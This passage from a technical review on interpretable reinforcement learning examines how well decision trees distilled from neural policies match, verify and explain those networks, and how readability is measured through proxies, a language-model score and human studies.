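Bastani and colleagues give an example in which the first and third comparisons favour one copy and the second favours the other. Here the horizon is 30 moves and their constant α is 0.5. An agent starts in the middle of a row of positions numbered −9 to 9. It can move left or right, and at position −8 it can also go down to a prize worth 30. Position 9 has a prize worth 29.5, and position −9 is a dead end worth nothing. Later rewards count in full. The original policy is the best possible one, and it goes left eight times and then down. One copy always goes left, so it misses the turn at −8 and ends up in the dead end. The other copy always goes right.

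| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Matching actions where the original goes | 8 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Matching actions where the copy goes | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Return | 0 | 29.5 |
| Loss in return | 30 | 0.5 |

In their appendix, Bastani and colleagues give the disagreement rates as 1/T and 1 − 1/T, where T is the horizon. With T = 30, these would be 1/30 and 29/30, but the second rate doesn't fit the chain they draw. Both copies finish after ten moves, and the one that goes right disagrees with the original on nine of them. The rates are therefore 1/10 and 9/10 of the moves made, or 1/30 and 9/30 of the horizon. This doesn't affect their conclusion, because it is still true that only the first rate shrinks towards zero in longer chains.

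They propose scoring each move by V(s) − Q(s, a), where a is the action the copy takes, and they prove that these scores add up to exactly the loss in return. The first eight moves to the right score 0, since the original policy could still turn round and reach the larger prize in time, and the ninth scores 0.5. For the copy that goes left, the single wrong move at −8 scores 30.

However, VIPER doesn't weight each mistake by the exact return it loses. It weights each state by the return that the worst action there would lose. In this chain the worst action is always disastrous, because going down anywhere except at −8 ends the episode with no reward, so every position from −8 to 8 has a weight of 30. The copy that goes left makes one mistake, for a weighted error of 30, and the copy that goes right makes nine, for 270. The copy that earns nothing therefore scores better under VIPER's weighting.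 The example is a good reason to measure return, but it doesn't show that VIPER's weights are a good substitute for it.

The theory has a similar gap. The standard guarantee for DAgger says that the loss in return is at most

u × T × ε

plus a term that hardly grows with T. Here ε is the error rate in training and u is the most that a single wrong action can cost. Suppose a task lasts 200 steps and earns a point per step, and one mistake can forfeit everything. An error rate of 1 per cent then gives a bound of 200 × 200 × 0.01 = 400 points, which is twice the maximum score and therefore useless. Bastani and colleagues prove a bound without u, in which ε is the weighted error, so it can stay small if the copy is accurate in the critical states. But the proof needs a type of model for which fitting is a convex problem, meaning roughly that the search can't get stuck in a poor solution. Decision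 trees are not such a model. The guarantee covers a more general algorithm called Q-DAgger, and VIPER is a heuristic version of it.

### When the tree is too small

A small tree often can't represent everything the network does, and then imitating the network can be the wrong aim. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) tested this on 13 small tasks by comparing VIPER's trees with trees computed to maximise return directly. Each tree could contain at most seven tests. VIPER copied the best possible policy for each task, so any failures can't be due to a bad teacher.

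The clearest failure was on a 12 by 12 frozen lake, where an agent must reach a goal without falling into holes and often slips sideways. On a scale where random moves score 0 and the best policy scores 1, VIPER's trees averaged 0.19 and the directly optimised trees 0.68. Vos and Verwer plotted 10,000 runs to find out why. The teacher often crosses the right side of the lake, so VIPER used some of the tree's few leaves to copy the teacher's moves there. But the tree never reached the right side, and it had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left. Matching the teacher on the right side would raise the share of matching actions without improving the tree's score.

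VIPER did better than the direct method in tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, scoring 0.80 while the direct method reached only 0.43 in its two hours of computing time. VIPER can also learn from a simulator, whereas the direct method needs a complete description of the task. A tree can copy a policy exactly if its size doesn't matter. On a three-dimensional navigation task, a tool called dtcontrol reproduced the best policy perfectly with 68 tests, but seven tests were enough to earn the same return.

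Small trees cause further trouble when several agents have to cooperate. Suppose two defenders must each cover a different target. If one tree sends its defender to the wrong target, the other defender's correct move may achieve nothing. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) therefore grows a team's trees together, one level at a time, to a maximum depth of six. While growing one tree, the method predicts what the other trees will do and drops training examples in which too few of the agents would act correctly. The developers intend to deploy the trees, so they evaluate how well the trees perform rather than how closely they match the networks.

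### What the proofs about VIPER's trees cover

Bastani and colleagues also intended their trees to replace the networks. They chose trees mainly because a computer can check them, and they verified trees for three kinds of task.

In a toy version of Pong, a paddle at the bottom of a box has to keep a bouncing ball in play. A network learned to play perfectly, and VIPER copied it into a tree with 31 nodes that also got the maximum score in tests, 250 time steps without a miss. The developers then tried to prove that the tree never loses. Within each region of the state space, the ball and the paddle move according to linear equations, so the rules of the game and the tree's tests can be written as one logical formula. They used Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, to look for a starting position in the upper half of the box from which the ball fails to return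 there within 40 steps. If there is none, the ball always returns to the upper half, where the same argument applies again, so the tree can play forever.

Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can oscillate and miss it. The developers fixed this in two separate ways, by adding a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the problematic region, and by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. After either change, Z3 proved that no counterexamples remained.

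The other results concern cart-pole, the pole-balancing task from the previous section, and the Atari version of Pong.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | What they proved | Main assumptions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong | 31, before the repair | The tree never loses, after either repair | No friction, perfect bounces, vertical speed of at least 1 | Under 5 seconds |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 | The pole stays up for the first ten steps | Linear approximation of the physics, start close to upright | 1.5 seconds |
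| Cart-pole, balancing in place | 3, with a linear formula in each leaf | The system settles at its target if every variable starts within 0.03 of it | A more accurate polynomial approximation | 3.9 seconds |
| Atari Pong | 769 | At each of five states, small changes to the inputs don't change the action | None about how the game works | Under 3 seconds per state |

Some of these guarantees are much narrower than "verified" might suggest. The first cart-pole proof covers ten steps, while a test run with the maximum score lasts 200. The tree verified in the second proof was copied from a controller from classical control theory rather than from a neural network, because the developers found that neither the network nor the tree copied from it was stable in the required sense.

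"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" (2018) couldn't prove that its tree wins at Atari Pong, because no equations describing the game were available. It instead measured how far the inputs could change before the tree's action changed, and found distances from 0.5 to 2.8 at five random states. On a neural network with the same inputs, Reluplex, then a leading verification tool for such networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour. These times show how large the advantage of trees was in 2018, but not how current tools would perform.

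If the tree is deployed, its proof applies to the policy in use, as long as the real system behaves like the assumed one. For example, the repair with the longer paddle changes the game but not the tree, so the proof only holds for games with a 9-unit paddle.

### When the network stays in control

If the network keeps playing and the tree only explains it post hoc, a proof about the tree is about a different policy from the one in use. In a footnote on the toy Pong experiment, Bastani and colleagues mention that the original network didn't have the fault that Z3 found in the tree. They add that they have no way of knowing whether the network has other faults. An engineer who used the tree to explain the network would have wrongly reported an oscillating paddle, and could have missed real problems that the tree didn't reproduce.

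The Atari tree is also limited as an explanation because its listed inputs describe only the ball and the player's own paddle, while the network it was copied from plays from images of the whole screen. If that network depended on the opponent's paddle, like the agent that Delfosse and colleagues examined, the tree could not show this, even though both policies have perfect scores.

The three comparisons may also fail to expose such a gap. A tree that always goes right would get a perfect result on all three against the corridor network that depends on the lamp, because the lamp was always lit in training. The two policies differ only in states that neither has visited.

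A proof about the tree might carry over to the network if the two match closely enough. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, tried this with teams of simulated drones that exchange messages and search a grid for three targets. In teams of five, the trees matched the networks in 97.9 per cent of 20,000 test decisions. A program called PRISM then calculated the probability of various events if the drones followed the trees. The probability of a collision was 0.3 per cent, below the limit of 1 per cent.

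They also proved a bound for the networks. If a tree and a network make the same choice at every step, they produce the same episode, so their risks can differ only by the probability that they disagree at least once. This gives

risk with the network ≤ risk with the tree + H × ε

where H is the number of steps and ε is the disagreement rate. With 200 steps and a disagreement rate of 2.1 per cent, the risk is at most 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. Since no probability exceeds 1, this tells us nothing, as Farooq and Iqbal say themselves. To keep the bound below their 1 per cent limit, the disagreement rate would have to be at most 0.0035 per cent, or about one decision in 29,000. They couldn't even have measured such a low rate with 20,000 decisions.

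They therefore simulated the networks for 10,000 episodes and compared the results with the calculations for the trees.

| Event | Trees, calculated | Networks, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Drones keep the minimum distance | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Team finds all three targets | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The collision figures are close, apparently because of where the disagreements happen. Only 7 per cent of the disagreements were in states where two drones were adjacent or nearly adjacent, while 68 per cent were in crowded areas, where they affected the search more than safety. The same overall agreement can therefore have quite different consequences for each property.

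But the evidence that drones controlled by the networks rarely collide comes from the simulation, which Farooq and Iqbal could have run without any trees. They say that their method verifies an abstraction, not the networks. Even for the trees, the calculation relies on estimates of how neighbouring drones behave. They mention tools that query the network directly while building the model to be checked, instead of copying it into a tree, but these only work for single agents.

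As explanations, their trees also depend heavily on inputs that people designed. Given only the networks' 14 raw observations, the trees matched 78.2 per cent of the networks' decisions. The rest of the agreement came from designed features such as the distance to the nearest target. These features predict what the drones do, but the networks may compute something else that usually leads to the same action.

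### How recent methods report fidelity

SILVER, a method from 2025, builds a copy out of feature scores. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, first calculate Shapley values for many states. These divide the difference between the network's action and its average action among the inputs. The method groups states with similar values, looks for states on the border between two groups, and fits a straight-line boundary to them. For a cart-pole network trained with an algorithm called DQN, this produces the rule

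```
if -0.5 x - 0.687 v - 1.09 a - w - 0.018 > 0:  push left
else:  push right
```

with the same symbols as in the *DiPRL* program: x and v for the cart's position and velocity, a and w for the pole's angle and angular velocity. Li and colleagues made similar rules for networks trained with two other algorithms, PPO and A2C. All three rules scored the maximum of 500 in ten test episodes. The paper reports no agreement scores.

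This is good evidence that the rules balance the pole, but very weak evidence that they explain the networks. The rules have different coefficients but all get the maximum score, so the returns would have looked just as good if Li and colleagues had accidentally presented the PPO rule as an explanation of the DQN network. On a second task, in which a car has to get out of a valley, the rules copied from PPO and A2C scored higher than their networks. Higher scores are welcome if the rules will be used to drive the car, but they prove that the rules behave differently from the networks they are supposed to explain.

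Two follow-ups report both agreement and return, and find that the two often diverge. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2025) extended the method to Atari games with up to 18 actions by labelling the border states with the network's own actions. In Ms. Pac-Man, one copy matched the network in 82.9 per cent of states but performed badly. In Road Runner, another copy matched the network in only 54.7 per cent of states but outperformed it. The method finds one border state for each pair of actions, so the copies were based on very little data, with just 36 states for the nine actions in Ms. Pac-Man.

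In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted their copies to all the states the network visited, rather than just the border states. They still found that higher agreement did not guarantee higher return. In a spacecraft-landing game, a decision tree matched a DQN network in 78.0 per cent of states but earned only 45.6 per cent of the network's return. Logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each action, matched the network in 73.0 per cent of states and earned 198.4 per cent of its return. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the primary measure and agreement a secondary diagnostic.

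Putting return before agreement is right for a copy that will fly the spacecraft, but agreement should come first if the copy is meant to explain the network. A copy that earns twice the network's return and acts differently in more than a quarter of states flies the spacecraft better, but it will mislead someone who studies it to learn how the network flies.

Agreement scores also need a baseline. In both Atari games, the A2C network in the *ReShap* study always took the same action, so any copy could match it perfectly, and Qian and colleagues rightly call these results uninformative. Less extreme cases are easier to overlook. If a network takes one action 70 per cent of the time, a rule that always names that action scores 70 per cent. Reporting the frequency of the most common action next to the agreement score would show readers how much the copy has captured.

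Counting exact matches doesn't work when the network outputs a continuous quantity, such as a motor's torque. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) reports the mean squared error and the correlation between the network's torque and the tree's, along with return and the share of runs in which the tree maintains balance for 1,000 steps. The paper argues that a strong correlation confirms that the tree has captured the network's overall strategy. But the mean squared error and the correlation, like the share of matching actions, are averages over states, so a few large errors at critical moments may hardly affect them.

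For the Atari games, both follow-ups to SILVER use a neural network to compress the screen into 16 numbers. The copied tree then applies tests to those numbers, such as whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. Nobody has established what feature 13 represents, and Qian and Zhao list this as a limitation. If such a tree were deployed, part of the policy would still be a neural network, and a proof about the tree would not cover that part.

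## Measuring readability without readers

A decision tree can win every game and be proven correct, yet still be impossible for people to read. Researchers who assess readability without human readers usually rely on proxy measures, such as the number of nodes in the tree or the time a computer needs to run it. Different proxies correspond to different kinds of reading.

### Working out one action, or reading the whole policy

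Lipton (2016) suggests in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a person fully understands a model only if they can take an input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. He calls this simulatability, and notes that it could refer either to the model's total size or to the work needed for a single output.

In a decision tree, these can be very different. To find one action, a reader starts at the top and follows one branch after each test. In a balanced tree, each further level doubles the number of leaves but adds only one comparison:

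| Leaves | Tests in the whole tree | Comparisons for one action |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 64 | 63 | 6 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 10 |

A co-worker can use the 64-leaf tree to find the robot's next action in six tests, but an inspector who wants to know whether the robot ever turns left near a staircase may have to check all 64 leaves. The tree that Bastani and colleagues copied from an Atari Pong policy has 384 tests, but if it were balanced, finding an action would take at most nine.

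Real trees are rarely balanced. In the worst case, a 64-leaf tree is one long chain, and some actions take 63 comparisons. The average number of comparisons per action also depends on which states the agent visits, so even for a chain it may be low if the agent spends most of its time in states that need only a few comparisons.

The two senses are the same for a weighted sum. The one-line CartPole program from the *DiPRL* paper uses its whole formula for every action, and a neural network uses nearly all its weights.

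Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently readable, since a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network. He concedes that the "reasonable time" a person may take to work through a model's calculations is subjective, but thinks human limits keep the disagreement to several orders of magnitude. That range is still wide, since a tree with 7 tests and one with 700 are only two orders of magnitude apart.

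### Timing and weighing 40,000 policies

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, turned each of Lipton's senses into a measurement. They distilled neural networks into roughly 40,000 policies from 15 baseline classes, including decision trees and small neural networks. For each policy, they measured inference time, which is how long a computer takes to choose an action, and size in bytes.

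Before measurement, every policy was "unfolded", or rewritten as plain Python that performs one simple operation at a time. Without this step, the timings would partly compare software libraries. A library can calculate a whole layer of a network in one highly optimised call, but a person working by hand has to do each multiplication separately.

The trees were faster than the small networks but not always smaller. Suppose a task has eight inputs and four actions, and we compare a balanced 64-leaf tree with a network that has two hidden layers of four units each. The network has 8 × 4 + 4 × 4 + 4 × 4 = 64 weights plus 12 other constants, and it uses all of them to choose each action. The tree uses six comparisons. But the full printout of the tree contains 63 tests and 64 actions, while the network's contains 76 numbers and some repetitive arithmetic. The tree is much faster to work through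 but may well be larger, so whether trees are more readable than networks can depend on which of Lipton's two senses is used.

Kohler and colleagues also compared these scores with the return on tasks including Pong, the Atari game Seaquest and LunarLander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft. No class of policy gave the best trade-off between the two on every task, and simpler policies did not always have lower returns. This is a good reason to measure each policy rather than assume a tree will be best.

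Inference time is also biased, in that it probably understates how much harder formulas are for people than simple tests are. Unfolded Python takes about as long to compare two numbers as to multiply them, whereas a person can quickly check whether 0.42 is above 0.40 but would need a calculator to work out 48.79 × 0.013.

Networks that scored as smaller and faster also took less time to verify, which makes sense because a verification tool has fewer calculations to analyze. Kohler and colleagues timed verification only for neural networks, so their result doesn't show how well the proxies predict verification time for trees or for policies of different kinds.

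The proxies' rankings broadly led to the same conclusions as earlier user studies, but no one was asked to read any of the 40,000 policies. This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because user studies usually compare a handful of model types, and a proxy can rank trees and networks correctly while being useless for choosing between two trees. The proxies also sometimes contradict each other. If a tree is faster than a network but larger, a study in which people found trees easier to read supports inference time as a proxy and counts against size.

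Testing readers directly is feasible. Two later studies, one by Qian and Zhao and one by Qian and colleagues, asked people to work out the actions of decision trees copied from neural networks that play Ms. Pac-Man.

### How well the counts track people

Researchers outside reinforcement learning have compared such counts with what people can do. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) is the closest check on inference time, and it counts the operations a computer performs when it runs a model on one input. In its example tree, an input that ends at a leaf five levels down takes 17 operations, and one that ends ten levels down takes 32. The researchers then asked 1,000 people to work through small trees, weighted sums and neural networks by hand, and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they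 had really tried.

As the number of operations rose, people took longer, but their accuracy clearly fell only for trees. They gave the right output for 77 per cent of the trees, 64 per cent of the weighted sums and 60 per cent of the networks, where guessing would have given 50 per cent. Every network needed more operations than any weighted sum, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of operations from the effect of the model type. It supports using inference time to predict how long people will take, but gives much less reason to use it to predict their mistakes.

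Leaf counts also have some support, but only for small trees. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) showed trees with 3 to 11 leaves to data-mining experts, students and other computing specialists. Participants rated how easy 11 of these trees were to comprehend, and the average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, 0.88 with the number of nodes and 0.57 with depth.

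The time people took to answer questions, however, depended most on the depth of the relevant leaf. This fits Lipton's distinction. People judged the whole tree by its size, but the effort of using it depended mainly on the path they followed. A researcher should therefore count leaves to predict ratings, but measure path lengths to predict how quickly an operator can check an action. Piltaver and colleagues warn against extending their results to more complex trees.

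Neither count reflects whether the names in a tree are meaningful, which also affected people's preferences in the same study. On a scale from −3 to 3, people preferred a tree with meaningful names to the same tree with random names by 1.54 on average. They preferred a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by only slightly more, 1.92. The copied Atari trees from the previous section contain tests on "feature 13". If someone discovered what feature 13 was and gave it a sensible name, the trees would be far easier to read, but their leaf count would stay the same.

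The way a program divides up its logic also affects its readability. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) recruited 600 people to check whether recommendations of meals or medicines for aliens followed from a set of rules. Each added line of rules slowed people down by 3 to 4 seconds. Each new concept, such as a line defining "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", added about 8 seconds in the meal version and 5 in the medical one. Repeating a term added only a little over 2 seconds. People were 12 to 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept wherever it was needed instead of defining it on a separate line.

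Accuracy hardly changed in most of these comparisons, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy before speed and the analysis excluded people who failed the practice questions. Still, the differences in time are a problem for any measure based on length. Spelling out a concept several times can make a program longer in bytes but quicker to check. Programmers often name intermediate results instead, which may improve the program's score on a measure based on bytes.

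### A language model as the reader

The language-model score that Bashir and colleagues proposed takes account of names and structure. It is called LINT, short for "LLM-based interpretability", and uses one language model to explain a program in ordinary language and another to rebuild the program from the explanation. If the rebuilt program behaves like the original, the explanation must have captured what matters, and they take this as a sign that the original was readable. For a set of n programs,

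LINT = (B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ) / n

where Bᵢ measures how similarly the i-th program and its rebuilt version behave, usually from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical.

Without rules for the explanation, the first model could give the second a neural network's weights one by one, and an unreadable program would get a perfect score. Bashir and colleagues therefore instructed the first model to explain the program at a high level, without going line by line or using programming jargon, although it could include numbers. A third model checked for jargon and requested a new explanation if it found any. The second model tried to rebuild each program five times, and the best attempt counted.

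They tested the score on MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources, construct buildings and train units to fight. They compared behaviour in three ways:

- **Actions:** the share of game states in which both programs choose the same action.
- **Outcomes:** the share of ten opponents against which both get the same result, whether a win, a draw or a loss.
- **Features:** the difference in how many units and buildings of each type they produce and how many resources they collect. Here 0 means identical, so lower is better.

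Each measure has a weakness. Many actions in MicroRTS are workers collecting resources, so two programs with very different strategies can still choose the same action most of the time. Outcomes are not very informative if almost any program can beat the opponents. The features count units but don't record what the units do.

Bashir and colleagues had no readability ratings to compare the scores with, so they made programs harder to read by adding lines that don't affect behaviour. They did this to 20 computer-written programs and 10 human-written ones. The computer-written programs got 10 extra lines at level 1 and 23 at level 2, and the human-written ones got 38 and 71.

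| Programs and measure | Original | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-written, actions | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| Computer-written, outcomes | 0.840 | 0.705 | 0.490 |
| Computer-written, features (lower is better) | 0.133 | 0.272 | 0.418 |
| Human-written, actions | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Human-written, outcomes | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Human-written, features (lower is better) | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

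All the scores got worse as the clutter increased. As a baseline, replacing each computer-written program with a different one picked at random from the same 20 gives scores of 0.733 for actions, 0.615 for outcomes and 0.418 for features. At level 2, rebuilding a program from its explanation worked no better than this random replacement, although a score of 0.73 for actions looks respectable without the baseline.

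A second test used ten C programs for familiar tasks, such as calculating factorials and sorting, together with deliberately confusing versions from the International Obfuscated C Code Contest. The models rebuilt all the normal versions, which scored 1, and none of the confusing ones, which scored 0.

These tests show that LINT responds to clutter and obscurity, but not that it is better than counting lines, which would have put the three versions of each MicroRTS program in the same order. A more demanding test would use programs of equal length that people find easier or harder to read. The test on C programs has another weakness, because a language model can write a working sorting program from the explanation "this program sorts a list", which leaves out how the original did it. For MicroRTS, Bashir and colleagues guarded against this by having a model write programs without any explanation,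 and these were much less similar to the originals.

One of their examples shows how a high score can hide a misreading. A program's instructions for training workers were in a nested loop, which gave them priority over everything else. The explanation mentioned the workers but not this priority, and the rebuilt program left out the nested loop. The two programs still behaved identically by all three measures, because a player at the start of the game doesn't have the resources for any of the alternatives. Someone who relied on the explanation to adapt the program to a game with more starting resources might not expect it to put training workers first.

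Bashir and colleagues warn that a language model may encode much more knowledge of strategy games than a beginner has, so a program that is readable to the model may be obscure to the intended audience. The reverse can happen when the program is in a language unfamiliar to the model. They also say nobody should use LINT as a training objective, since a system that optimised it could learn to get around the rules for explanations.

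All the experiments used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and no validation of LINT with newer models seems to have been published. Stronger models would not necessarily make LINT a better measure. If a model could easily ignore 70 useless lines, a cluttered program would score high even though a person would still have to read through them.

Recent work on other kinds of explanation gives more reason for caution. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that replace people in tests of explanations. The models had to predict a text classifier's labels, including its mistakes. The classifier was wrong on half the test examples, so a model that always gave the true label would score 0.5. But models that saw only the task description and the label names scored above 0.7 on several datasets. They seemed to share many of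 the classifier's mistakes without having learned anything about it.

Explanations added little to these scores. In one case, a method described the concept of a dentist with words like "teeth" and "dentistry", while another offered "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against it, and both got the same average score of 0.712. When the experimenters replaced the labels with neutral names such as "Class 0", a trivial explanation that revealed which label each name stood for scored highest.

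Poché and colleagues did not test LINT, and rebuilding a program is harder to fake than guessing a label. But in both procedures, a model can score well by using what it already knows or information that leaks through the explanation. Users of LINT would benefit from reporting a baseline without explanations, as Bashir and colleagues did for MicroRTS, and from repeating the test with several models. In Poché and colleagues' study, explanations helped slightly with three of the four models, but the pattern reversed with the fourth.

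### Cutting leaves without losing return

If fewer leaves make a tree more readable, the obvious next step is to remove as many as possible. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, started with trees of up to 1,024 leaves that they had copied from neural networks. On some tasks, the networks had already lost a lot in the copying:

| Task | Return of the network | Return of the copied tree |
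|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah, running on two legs | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d, walking on two legs | 3,917 | 1,815 |

Trees seem a poor fit for the walking and running tasks, at least at this size. In LunarLander, the tree did better than the network, which Ringer and Tokic suggest may have been overfitted. Using a readable tree instead of a network can therefore greatly reduce performance, leave it unchanged or improve it, depending on the task.

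Their best pruning method runs the policy, counts how often it visits each node and tries to remove the least visited ones. It then runs the smaller tree and keeps the change only if the return is high enough. One setting limits how much return a single step may lose, and another sets a floor for the whole process. If the original tree earns 100 points, for example, the settings might let each step lose up to 10 points but never let the return fall below 70. However, the pseudocode in the appendix takes the lower of the two limits where the main text takes the higher, which would allow the return to fall below the floor over several steps.

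In CartPole, the method reduced the tree to six leaves without hurting performance. The continuous version of LunarLander, in which the agent controls its engines more finely, was less orderly:

| Leaves | Average return | Spread (±) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 | 157.2 |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 |

The 32-leaf tree achieves 87 per cent of the return with 3 per cent of the leaves. But removing one more leaf lowered the score by 38 points, and the spread of scores is very wide. The best result from a long series of noisy measurements is probably partly luck, so the 32-leaf tree should be tested on new landings before anyone relies on its score.

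Ringer and Tokic describe their results as consistent improvements in interpretability. But they measure interpretability by the number of leaves, so pruning, which removes leaves, was certain to improve it. Their experiments do show how many leaves each task needs, which is a useful finding about policies. They acknowledge that leaf count may not be a sufficient measure, that a larger tree with clear attributes can be easier to read than a smaller one, and that user studies are still needed.

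Optimising a readability proxy too far can also make an explanation uninformative. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization (2019)* compares two decision trees for a mushroom dataset. The shorter one tests only whether the mushroom has no odour, which makes it as simple as a tree can be, but it reveals hardly anything about the network it was meant to explain. The longer one, with about six tests on an average path, shows which combinations of features lead to each prediction.

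Pruning by visits carries a similar risk for copied policies. Suppose the lamp in the robot's corridor went out in a few training runs, and the copied tree correctly records that the network turns left in the dark. The agent rarely visits that branch, so it will be among the first candidates for removal. Without it, the tree always goes right and gets slightly more reward, so the method accepts the change. This fixes a fault if the tree will control the robot, but if the tree is supposed to explain the network, it hides that fault from the engineer who needs to know about it.

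For a tree that will be deployed, fewer leaves at the same return is a real gain in simplicity, and no reader is needed to establish it. How far this makes the tree easier for people to read depends on its size. CartPole's reduction from eight leaves to six falls within the range that Piltaver and colleagues tested, so people would probably rate the smaller tree as easier, although the participants in that study read trees about animals. LunarLander's reduction from 1,024 leaves to 32 is much larger, but even the smaller tree has almost three times as many leaves as the largest one they tested.

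## Human tests of trees and programs

Only a few researchers have given outsiders a tree or program that controls an agent and measured what they could do with it. In most of these experiments, participants work out what the policy will do next, and in one they edit the policy to improve it.

### Working out actions by hand

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) train trees directly by reinforcement learning. During training, the policy blends the two branches below each test, so a small change to the test changes behaviour only slightly. After training, the method turns each test into an ordinary comparison between one input and a threshold.

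Fifteen people worked with three cart-pole policies: a tree, a rule list (a tree in which passing any test leads straight to an action) and a neural network. They used each policy to work out the action in five states. They then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" from 1 to 7.

Participants rated the tree and the rule list significantly higher than the network and finished faster with them. The published test statistics imply large effects. The type of policy accounts for about 58 per cent of the variation in ratings, leaving aside differences between participants (F(2, 28) = 19.12). The test statistic for time was 26, out of a maximum of 30 that would mean the policies ranked in the same order by time for all 15 participants.

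But these results cover only speed and opinion. Silva and colleagues don't report how many actions participants worked out correctly, so the faster participants weren't necessarily accurate. They also simplified the network, leaving out activation functions and reducing the weights to make the arithmetic easier. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it, so the study probably understates how hard real networks are to follow.

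Cart-pole also suits readable trees unusually well. The tree scored 499.5 out of 500 after its conversion to ordinary tests. In LunarLander, the same conversion cut the best tree's average reward from 97.9 to −88, so participants would have been reading a policy that failed at the task.

A later study, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), did measure accuracy. It presented driving policies as a tree, a paragraph of text or a neural network, and participants worked out the car's acceleration and lane change three times for each. The tree and the paragraph were easier to simulate and quicker to check than the network, and participants rated them as more interpretable (p < 0.001). Adding context generally made accuracy and ratings slightly worse for all three, perhaps because it led people to think about what a sensible driver would do when the task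 was to follow the rules as written.

Both studies use a neural network as their main comparison, which is easy to beat because hardly anyone expects people to calculate a network's output by hand. The studies provide little evidence about which trees people can read.

Neither of the two recent studies of Ms. Pac-Man trees had a comparison condition. Qian and Zhao recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, and Qian and colleagues recruited 50 people for a study with the same design. The papers also share two authors, so it is safer not to count them as independent. Participants worked out the tree's action in four trials, and the researchers recorded their accuracy, response times and trust in the tree. Qian and Zhao conclude that their method substantially improves human understanding, but every participant read a decision tree, so the study had no baseline for measuring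 an improvement.

The trees' inputs are also unnamed features. In one worked example, the reader goes right because feature 13 (6.81) is above 0.81. The reader then goes left twice, because feature 7 (0.00) is below 1.97 and feature 11 (11.71) is below 20.08, and arrives at action 7. Anyone who can compare decimals can do this without learning whether Ms. Pac-Man is chasing a pellet or fleeing a ghost. Even a perfect score would not show that people understand how the agent plays.

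### Better predictions, worse ratings

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, compared four readable forms of one policy. They recruited 231 people online and showed them a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Each participant received the car's policy as a decision tree, a text, a text with simpler wording and indentation, or a program of if-else statements.

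Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car. They then watched four eight-second clips and, after each, chose the car's next sequence of actions from five options. Finally, they repeated the prediction tasks with the explanation in front of them. The main score was

score = (c₁d₁ + … + c₄d₄ with the explanation) − (c₁d₁ + … + c₄d₄ without it)

where d is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the participant's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. Someone who was wrong at first with a confidence of 0.6 and then right with the same confidence gains 1.2 points on that question. The score can range from −8 to 8.

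| Compared with the simplified text | Tree | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions with the explanation, out of 4 | 1.26 more | No significant difference reported |
| Confidence-weighted score | 2.52 higher | 1.41 higher |
| Rating of usefulness | 29 points lower | 48 points lower |

People considered the text more useful, even though it led to one fewer correct prediction out of four, a substantial difference. A researcher who had collected only ratings would have recommended the text.

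The ratings also depended on how the first video ended, which was unrelated to the explanation. Some participants saw the car crash and others saw it reach the finish line, although the same policy was driving. Those who saw it succeed had a 12-point more favourable attitude towards the explainable agent but did not predict its actions any better.

The tree's advantage may not extend to people with little experience of computer science. Tambwekar and Gombolay found that this group did relatively better with the simplified text, with estimates of −2.16 for the tree and −1.44 for the program. They don't explain how these estimates combine with those in the table. If the table describes experienced participants and the new estimates are adjustments for inexperienced ones, the tree's advantage in the weighted score shrinks from 2.52 to 0.36 for inexperienced participants, and the program's disappears.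 Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computer science experience, or about a dozen per form, so the main result could rest on a small group.

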